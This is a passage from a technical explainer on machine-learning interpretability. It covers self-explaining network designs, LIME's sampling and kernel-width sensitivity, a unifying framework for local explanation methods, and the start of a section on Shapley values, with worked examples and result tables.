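
| | True value | Original network | With fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

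Both features were smaller than 1 in absolute value, so the intercept needed a smaller weight than either feature to make the same contribution. The original network put almost all of the prediction in the intercept. Anyone reading its weights would conclude that neither feature mattered, although its predictions were close to the best possible.

The last column shows the remedy, local fidelity regularization. For each training row, the method picks a similar row with the same class or a similar outcome, and creates an artificial point at a random position on the line between them. It then makes two predictions for that point, one with the weights the network computes for the point and one with the weights from the original row. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two predictions over several such points. Suppose the network has put all the weight on feature 1 at (2,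 4), and the artificial point is (2, 5). The network predicts 17 there, but the old weights of 7 and 0 still give 14, so the penalty is 9. The correct weights give 17 and no penalty.

A gradient penalty would serve the same purpose. Hammer and colleagues avoid it because a deep network's gradient can fluctuate over tiny distances, and because training with the penalty means differentiating the network twice, which takes a lot of memory and time.

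They also tested the method on XAI-Bench, a set of artificial functions for which the correct attributions are available. On a function made of steps, the new penalty reduced the error of the weights as a local description of the model from 3.95 to 0.13, while LIME's explanations of an ordinary network had an error of 3.20. Much of this improvement is to be expected, since the penalty minimises nearly the same quantity. A more independent check is the correlation with Shapley values, which rose from 0.34 to 0.81 on the step function but stayed near zero on a smoother non-linear function, with and without the penalty. Kadra and colleagues had reported 0.74 for the original network on the benchmark's non-linear function. The figures for LIME differ just as widely between the two papers, so the test setups probably differ.

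On seven real datasets, the penalty raised the mean AUC from 0.808 to 0.818, with gains on five. TabResNet averaged 0.787 and CatBoost 0.829. Logistic regression averaged 0.820, so on these datasets the changing weights did not improve accuracy over fixed ones. That may not hold elsewhere, because Hammer and colleagues chose datasets on which standard methods do relatively badly and left out the largest ones. The penalty can also be too strong, as on a dataset with 1,636 features, where the AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.752.

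Even weights that describe the neighbourhood perfectly do not settle how to divide an interaction among the parts. Close to the input 111, the example network equals −3 + 6z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃, so a mesomorphic copy with perfect local fidelity would output these weights. The contributions of 6, 5 and −1 sum to 10, and adding the intercept of −3 gives the output of 7. Parts 1 and 2 each receive the full 4 from their interaction, and the intercept offsets the double counting, so it no longer equals the output with all parts absent, which is 1. Hammer and colleagues leave the fair division of interactions among the weights to future work.

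### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, obtain weights that depend on the input without a separate network to produce them. An ordinary ReLU network also reduces to one linear function at each input, but they note that people generally can't make sense of its weights. Their design changes the neuron itself:

output = |c|ᴮ⁻¹ × (ŵ · x)

Here ŵ is the neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1, ŵ · x is the usual weighted sum, and c is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and x. The designer sets B, and B = 1 gives an ordinary linear neuron. With a larger B, the neuron's output shrinks when the input points away from its weights.

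For a given input, |c|ᴮ⁻¹ is a number, so the neuron multiplies its input by a fixed set of weights, and a whole layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Multiplying the layers' matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight in the row of W(x) for that class. Böhle and colleagues remove the ReLUs and other standard components that would break this equality. They also store each colour twice, as its value and as 1 minus its value, because a black pixel would otherwise be all zeros and could never contribute.

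The neuron's output is at most the length of x, and equals it only if x and ŵ point in the same direction. Training favours large outputs for the correct class, so it turns the weights towards patterns typical of that class. A row of W(x), displayed as an image, then tends to resemble the object. Böhle and colleagues converted four common types of image network in this way and report accuracy similar to that of the originals on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

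The contributions sum exactly to the output, but a pixel's contribution is not the effect of removing that pixel. For example, a neuron with B = 2, ŵ = (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. The first input contributes all of this, and the second contributes 0 because its weight is 0. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3, because the input then points exactly along ŵ. The second input lowered the output by reducing the first input's effective weight, which its contribution of 0 does not show. When x and ŵ point the same way, W(x) correctly describes the effect of small changes, and training pushes the network toward this alignment.

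### Scores from small patches

Another way to get a readable sum is to fix how the terms combine and limit what each term depends on. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this with image patches in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a widely used image network. They replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters, which mix neighbouring positions, with 1 × 1 filters, so that each feature in the last layer depends only on a small square of the image, at most 33 pixels wide in the largest version.

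The network turns every patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into one score per class. The logit for a class is the average of its patch scores. Plotting these scores at the positions of their patches gives a heat map for the class.

BagNets lost less accuracy than most people would expect from a model that ignores how patches are arranged. Their top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's five highest-scoring ones, was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. VGG-16, a network without this restriction, reached 90.1%. But VGG-16 dates from 2014 and better networks existed by 2019, so the gap between BagNets and the best classifiers was already wider than 2.5 points and has grown since. BagNets are also slower than an ordinary ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570.

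The heat maps showed that BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up their catch. BagNets also classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because it contained some green cucumber, whose edges look like an apple's. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, these heat maps let people spot patterns that would fail elsewhere.

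A BagNet cannot represent interactions between distant patches. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. A BagNet could reproduce the example network's interaction only if parts 1 and 2 fell within the same patch. Interactions within a patch are unrestricted, but the heat map doesn't explain them. It shows that the fingers raised the score for tench, but not which of their properties raised it.

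Brendel and Bethge also tested how additive ordinary networks are. They masked patches one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the total with the change from masking all the patches together. For VGG-16, the two agreed closely when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches, so a sum over patches approximates them less well than it does VGG-16.

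### Named concepts and leakage

A concept bottleneck model for identifying birds first scores named concepts, such as "yellow belly" or "black crown", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. The final classifier is usually linear, so the logit for each species is a sum of contributions from the concepts. An explanation might be that "yellow belly" added 1.2 to the logit for one species and "black crown" subtracted 0.4.

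Training such a model from scratch requires concept labels for every training image. Post-hoc versions avoid this by keeping an existing network fixed and fitting only the concept scores and the final classifier to its activations (the values in its last hidden layer). The concept labels come instead from a different set of images or from a model that matches images with text.

Because a score is a number on a continuous scale, it can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Scores of 0.91 and 0.94 for "yellow belly" both mean yes, but the difference between them could encode the shape of the wing, and the final classifier can use it. The explanation would then attribute the decision to the belly when it depended on the wing.

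Even random scores can preserve the information a classifier needs. Suppose two activations, a and b, determine the species. The scores a + b and a − 2b are meaningless as concepts, but a linear classifier can produce any weighted sum of a and b from them. More generally, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are enough to recover them exactly. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy with random scores approached that of the unrestricted network as the number of scores grew. Bottlenecks with named concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. The small loss of accuracy from a large bottleneck is therefore no evidence that its concepts match their names.

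Schmalwasser and colleagues call a post-hoc bottleneck faithful if its scores predict the true concepts as well as possible on the images the model will be used for. For bottlenecks trained on approximate labels, they derive a condition:

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) f(x)] = 0

Here c̃(x) is the training label, c(x) is the true label and f(x) is the activations. The condition holds if the labels are accurate, or if their errors are uncorrelated with the activations. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors do not, such as when a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water.

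They tested this on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, for which they had the true concepts. Besides training a final classifier on the scores, they applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, which works only if the scores mean what they are supposed to:

| Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
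| True labels, same kind of images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, images that look different | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

CLIP matches images with text, and Grounding DINO finds objects from a written description. With a trained classifier, all five bottlenecks look almost perfect. Using the correct rule instead reveals problems in three of them. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule barely beats random guessing, which would score 0.03. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, but its concept accuracy was still 0.85, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image. Both labelling models learned from natural images, so they may do better on photographs than on these shapes.

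The second row shows that accurate labels are not enough if the training images differ from those in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart by their activations. The more easily the classifier separated them, the worse the concept scores transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. This test needs no concept labels for the task, but checking for systematic label errors requires true labels for at least a sample. Passing these checks does not rule out leakage, because a score can predict its concept well and still carry other information.

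### Transformers with few weights

Each neuron in an ordinary network already computes a sum, but the sum has too many terms to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) shorten these sums by training transformers, the type of network behind large language models, with almost all weights at zero. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to trace, although, unlike in the other designs, the output is not one readable sum over the inputs.

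The models learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the share it keeps to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. About three quarters of the activations are also zero.

To measure how readable the result is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that still performed it to a set standard. They removed neurons and channels by freezing them at their average values, which is a form of ablation (overriding a component to see how the output changes). The circuit consists of the non-zero weights connecting the remaining components, and its size is the number of those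 weights. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the position of the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Freezing everything outside the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, but removing only the circuits greatly reduced it.

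Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a nested list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the signal would become too weak in long lists. The full model failed on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good fit to the inputs used to develop it. But Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

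A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models.

Sparse models lose more capability than the other designs do. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser worsens the model's predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves capability and makes circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far below the size of large language models. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

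To get around this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small layers, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. They train the sparse model to keep the dense model's output unchanged when the sparse model's activations replace the dense model's at some layer. The sparse model's circuits could then explain the dense model, although the results so far are preliminary.

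## Fitting a simple linear model around one prediction

A local surrogate can explain a network that already exists, whereas the designs in the previous section need a network trained with its explanation in mind. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known such method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME uses only a model's outputs, so it works the same way on neural networks, decision trees and every other model.

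### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first divides the input into parts that people can understand. These are words in a text, or superpixels (patches of adjacent, similar pixels) in an image. The network may work with something different, such as lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation refers only to the words or superpixels.

LIME then draws random masks by picking at random how many parts to keep, then which ones. For each mask, it deletes the dropped words or turns the dropped patches grey, runs the network on the result, and records the probability of the class it is explaining. These runs take most of the time. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

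Copies that resemble the original count for more. If x is the original and z an altered copy, the copy's weight is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the two. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a small σ, only copies that keep almost every part have any influence.

A linear model with hundreds of words would be hard to read, so LIME limits the explanation to K parts. It selects them with the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. A large penalty sets every weight to zero, and lowering it brings parts into the model a few at a time. Once LIME has K parts, it removes the penalty and refits their weights by weighted least squares.

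These steps approximate the solution to one problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The explanation ξ(x) is the model g that minimizes L + Ω. G is the family of allowed explanation models, here linear functions of a mask. L measures how badly g matches the network f near x, and equals the sum of π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over the samples z, where z′ is the mask that produced z. Ω measures the complexity of g, and here it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Checking every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME uses the lasso to select them.

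### The example network at different widths

With three parts there is no need to sample, because LIME can use all eight masks. Let the squared distance be the number of absent parts. If the kernel is so wide that all masks have equal weight, the fit is

g(z) = 0 + 4z₁ + 3z₂ − z₃

This is the best additive model from the section on additive models, and it predicts 6 at 111 instead of 7. With K = 2, the lasso drops part 3, and the fit becomes −0.5 + 4z₁ + 3z₂. This model predicts 6.5 at 111, which is closer to 7, but its mean squared error over the eight masks is 1.25, up from 1. So a close match on the explained input alone is weak evidence of fidelity.

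A narrower kernel changes the weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that weighting masks with this kernel is equivalent to drawing masks that keep each part independently with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). For the example network, the fit at any width is then

g(z) = (1 − 4p²) + (2 + 4p)z₁ + (1 + 4p)z₂ − z₃

| Kernel width σ | p | Constant | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Prediction at 111 |
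|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −1.14 | 4.92 | 3.92 | −1 | 6.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −2.86 | 5.93 | 4.93 | −1 | 7.00 |
| Close to zero | 1.00 | −3 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 7 |

Narrowing the kernel is enough to raise part 1's attribution from 4 to 6. The interaction between parts 1 and 2 is worth 4, and each part's attribution includes 4p of it. A very wide kernel splits the interaction equally between them, so the attributions add up to 6, as completeness requires. Each part gets the full 4 when the kernel is very narrow, as in the mesomorphic copy of the example network.

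The 6 from the narrow fit has a clear meaning, since it is exactly how much the output falls when part 1 alone is removed from 111. The fit matches the network on six of the eight masks and is wrong by 4 on the other two, 000 and 001, where parts 1 and 2 are both absent. Whether that error matters depends on what the user wants to know, and the network itself provides no basis for choosing one width over another.

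### Experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues' main test case was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. As with the asthma patients, held-out accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the held-out posts had the same pattern.

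To measure the effect on accuracy, they collected 819 web pages on each subject from other sources. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand, was more accurate on the web pages (69.0%) but less accurate on the held-out newsgroup posts (88.6%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier.

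They then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each person saw six posts with up to six highlighted words per classifier, and 100 people took part in each condition. People generally chose the better classifier, and did so more often when LIME selected the words than when a simple greedy method did. Because the greedy method also worked, much of the benefit may come from showing any influential words at all.

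In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words, and their deletions produced ten new classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen them. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average.

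The most famous experiment used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had made bad on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
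| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group that simply looked at the pictures again, so some of the change may come from the second look. The flaw was also easy to show with patches, because snow fills whole regions of a photograph.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested, without human subjects, whether LIME finds the right parts. They trained small models that used at most ten words for any review, then used LIME to pick ten words. It recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. This supports LIME's choice of parts on simple models, but it does not test the size of the weights, which changes with the kernel width.

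### Why repeated runs disagree

Because LIME draws its masks at random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on one image with two random seeds and 16,384 masks per run. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, on a similarity scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

They trace the problem to tiny weights. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, which they give as the default for images, a mask that removes one patch has a weight of about 1 in 9 million, and one that removes half the patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 in 100,000 random masks keep at least 19 patches, so a sample of 16,384 masks will usually include none of them. The fit then depends on the few masks that happen to be closest to the original.

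Common implementations also add a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights in the linear model by adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss. When the kernel gives the samples almost no weight, the penalty dominates and shrinks every attribution towards zero. The last row of the table above therefore holds only without this penalty. With the penalty, a narrow enough kernel gives a constant of about 7 and three attributions near zero.

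Tan and colleagues propose drawing masks that keep each patch with probability p, instead of drawing masks evenly and weighting them afterwards. This reaches the same limit with far fewer samples. A user also needs a kernel wider than 0.25, because at that width, with 20 patches, only about 2 samples in a million would differ from the original image, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

### The theory of LIME for tables

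More samples remove the random differences between runs, but not the influence of the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the weights converge to in the standard version for tables, which divides each feature into bins, by default four with equal shares of the data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The mask has a 1 for each feature whose sampled value falls in the same bin as its value in the input being explained, so an explanation might read "income between 20,000 and 35,000 raised the prediction".

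Some of their results are reassuring. With enough samples, features the model never uses get a weight of zero. If the model is additive, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's own curve. But with a very wide kernel, a feature's weight is proportional to the effect of its bin in the functional ANOVA of the sampled data, so the explanation is much less local than the method's name suggests.

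Other results show drawbacks of binning. Any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model's outputs for them differ. For a linear model, a feature's weight in the explanation is its coefficient times the gap between the average of its own bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. This weight can change with the number of bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, its coefficient is 1 and its value is 1. With four bins, the value falls in a bin with an average of 2.5, the other averages are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, and the weight is 3.33. With five bins, the value falls in the central bin, the other averages cancel out, and the weight is 0.

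Garreau and von Luxburg consider this cancellation a flaw because it can erase a meaningful feature. A weight near zero can be reasonable, since a value of 1 is close to the feature's average and so moves the output only slightly from its own average. The problem is that the weight can be 0 or 3.33 depending on a display setting.

In a model trained on wine data, they also found that a weight can change sign as the kernel width changes, so a user would read the same feature as raising the prediction at one width and lowering it at another. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default adequate. They also state that all weights go to zero as the width shrinks, even without a ridge penalty. This cannot be right in general, because their formula for linear models doesn't depend on the width. In the example network, too, the weights without a penalty tend to 6, 5 and −1 as the width shrinks.

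An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), used a different measure of distance and found that width had a stronger effect. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the model depends on both features equally. This cannot happen for a linear model with the standard weighting.

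Theory for other types of data is more limited. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for the weights LIME gives to words and finds that these weights are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the weight of a patch is similar to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

### Masked inputs unlike any real data

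A photograph with half its patches grey does not look like anything in the network's training data. Treating ImageNet images as vectors of pixel values, Tan and colleagues measured the distance between an image and its masked copies at about 0.7 times the length of the image's vector. The copies are this far from the original whatever weights the kernel gives them. LIME for tables samples each feature separately, so it can produce unrealistic combinations of feature values, as the marginal rule does. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among LIME's main weaknesses.

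*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which an adversary hid a model's bias behind harmless-looking LIME explanations. The attack works because most of the inputs LIME tests are unrealistic, and a model can behave differently on those than on real ones.

Tan and colleagues avoid grey patches by adding small random noise to the original image, so the explanation no longer depends on a reference colour. But because noise does not remove a patch, the explanation describes the effect of small changes to it and does not show what would happen if the patch were missing.

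A common safeguard is to report the linear model's R² on the weighted samples. This can expose a poor fit but miss a change in the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared LIME's output before and after numerical features were binned. The attributions changed, while R² stayed nearly constant. In the example network, the weighted fit is almost perfect at widths of 0.5 and below, but it does not reflect the error of 4 at masks 000 and 001.

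### Surrogates that can bend

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole image. And if the network is strongly non-linear even near the input, no linear model will match it there.

Several later methods address the second limit with a more flexible surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a non-linear surrogate and reports lower errors than LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a decision tree with soft splits. A soft split changes smoothly between the left and right branches, whereas an ordinary split sends each input down only one, so gradient descent can adjust all the soft splits together. Their method fits an ordinary tree to the weighted samples, converts it into a small neural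 network and then tunes the network.

They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. Fidelity in the table is R² on samples around each input. Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means the weights have the same proportions in every run.

| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
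|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.632 | 0.984 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The linear columns show that ordinary LIME's explanations can be stable and still be wrong. On six of the eight datasets, the linear model reproduced between 24% and 56% of the network's local variation, yet its explanations were almost identical from run to run.

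The neural tree fitted better on seven of the eight datasets but was less stable on all eight, most clearly on Digits. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the extra variation reflects greater expressive power and may help users find a more insightful explanation. That is hard to accept for someone who runs the method once, because the network and the input are the same each time, so differences between runs come from the method.

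The fidelity figures measure how well the whole tree fits, but a user may see only one number per feature. Those numbers summarize the tree, for example by its gradient at the input, and the summary is again a linear model that can fit worse than the tree. A user can read the tree's rules instead, but then the explanation is no longer a sum of contributions.

### Eight methods as local approximations

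LIME's objective turned out to describe more than LIME. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the network around one input. They write the shared problem as

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to it, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g after that change. The methods differ in the neighbourhood (the distribution of ξ) and in the loss. Some losses compare the outputs of f and g, and others compare their gradients.

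| Method | Neighbourhood of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random masks, weighted by closeness | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Output |
| Occlusion | One part removed at a time | Change in output |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the input | Output |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | Gradient |
| Vanilla gradients | Gaussian noise shrinking to zero | Gradient |
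| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number close to 1 | Gradient |

SmoothGrad adds noise to the input many times and averages the network's gradients at the noisy points. This average is the single list of weights w that minimizes the mean squared distance to those gradients, so SmoothGrad solves a fitting problem.

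In the example network at 111, the gradient for part 1 is 6 when the hidden unit is on and 2 when it is off. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on each input, the unit is on in 76% of samples, and SmoothGrad gives part 1 an attribution of 5.04. This attribution rises to 6 with very little noise and approaches 4 with a lot of noise. LIME reached the same two limits as its kernel width changed. Occlusion gives 6, 5 and −1, the same attributions as LIME with a very narrow kernel.

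Han and colleagues checked the correspondence on a network that predicts life expectancy in different countries. For 100 test points, they computed each method's explanations with a standard software library and again by solving the fitting problem, and the two sets of explanations closely agreed.

Han and colleagues require an explanation to approximate the network's function. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this framework because they can give different attributions to two networks that compute exactly the same function. Lundberg and Lee had included both methods in their own framework, which only requires an explanation to be a sum over parts.

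According to the framework, explanation methods may disagree about a prediction because each describes the network well, but on a different set of altered inputs.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It uses the distance between the network and the family of explanation models:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of the loss between f and g at x

Each possible explanation model in G has a largest error over all inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest errors. According to the theorem, however well an explanation g* fits one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error is at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood of the same input.

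The proof constructs that neighbourhood from the input where g* has its largest error, called the adversarial input. The new neighbourhood is the line segment from x₀ to the adversarial input. The largest error of g* on this segment is therefore its largest error anywhere, which by definition is at least the smallest worst-case error of any model in the family.

For the example network on masks, with absolute error as the loss, d(f, G) is 1. The equally weighted fit is off by exactly 1 on every mask, and no sum of single-part terms has a smaller maximum error. LIME's narrow fit is exact at 111 and on the three masks that remove one part, but it is off by 4 at 000, so its maximum error is at least 4 in any neighbourhood that includes 000.

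The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it guarantees only that the explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood, which may not be one the user cares about. The adversarial input may combine values that never occur together, or be so different from x₀ that nobody would expect one explanation to cover both. The bound also applies to the largest error on the line, so the average error there could still be small. The theorem doesn't show that two neighbourhoods a user cares about must conflict, or that any of the eight methods is better than another. If a linear model can match the network everywhere, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound.

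It does rule out a search for the best explanation in general, but it leaves open which neighbourhood to choose.

### Recovering a model that is already simple

To help with the choice, Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery. If the model to be explained is linear, a method that fits linear models should return that model. The test is easy to run because the right answer is known.

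For the model f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (10, 0), vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the model's coefficients, 2 and 3. Mask-based methods with a reference of zero instead return 20 and 0, the coefficients multiplied by the input's values, as do integrated gradients and gradient times input. Han and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a linear regression trained on the life expectancy data.

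Whether 20 and 0 is a failure depends on what the user wants to know. These numbers are the contributions of the two features relative to zero, and they add up to the prediction of 20. The coefficients 2 and 3 measure how the prediction responds to small changes in each feature, but they do not add up to the prediction. Han and colleagues note that the mask methods would return the coefficients if the loss were changed slightly so that g takes the altered input instead of the mask. For linear models, then, the test mostly distinguishes between two ways of reporting the same information.

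Their other example shows that masking can hide a feature's effect. A mask can only set a feature to its original value or the reference value. If the model is a sine wave and both values fall where the wave crosses zero, every mask gives the same output and the feature appears to do nothing. Adding continuous noise reveals the wave. They therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous features and masks for features that are naturally present or absent. A method that passes the test on simple models may still do badly on a complex one, so the test is only a minimum requirement.

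In their last experiment, they changed the features that each method had ranked least important for 100 predictions of the life expectancy network, and measured how much the output moved. If the ranking is good, the output should move little. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best. A benchmark that deletes features will therefore tend to favour methods fitted to deletions, even when the user of the explanation needs to know something else.

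## Shapley values and interaction terms

LIME users choose the kernel width, and in the example network part 1's attribution ranges from 4 to 6 depending on that choice. Shapley values follow fixed rules of fair division instead, so there is no width to choose. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. In an explanation, the players are the parts, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Users still have to decide what it means for a part to be absent.

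### An average over orders

Start with every part absent, switch the parts on one at a time, and credit each part with the change in the output at that moment. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all orders. If absence means zero, the example network gives:

| Order | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
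| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The credits in every row sum to 6, so the averages do too. Adding the baseline of 1 gives the prediction of 7.

Many orders share the same calculation, because a part's credit depends only on which parts came before it. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula for M parts:

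φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, where |S| is the number of parts in S and v is the value function. The factorial factor is the fraction of orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. With three parts, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one part, and 1/3 when S has two.

Occlusion, which removes one part at a time, gave 6, 5 and −1. These sum to 10 instead of 6 because the scores for parts 1 and 2 each include the full bonus of 4 that the two parts produce together.

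### The uniqueness theorem

The case for Shapley values rests on their properties. Lundberg and Lee, who named the approach SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), ask three things of an explanation model that is a sum over parts:

- **Local accuracy:** the sum equals the network's output on the input being explained. This is completeness with the baseline added back.
- **Missingness:** a part that is already absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
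- **Consistency:** if the network changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every set of other parts, the part's attribution does not fall.

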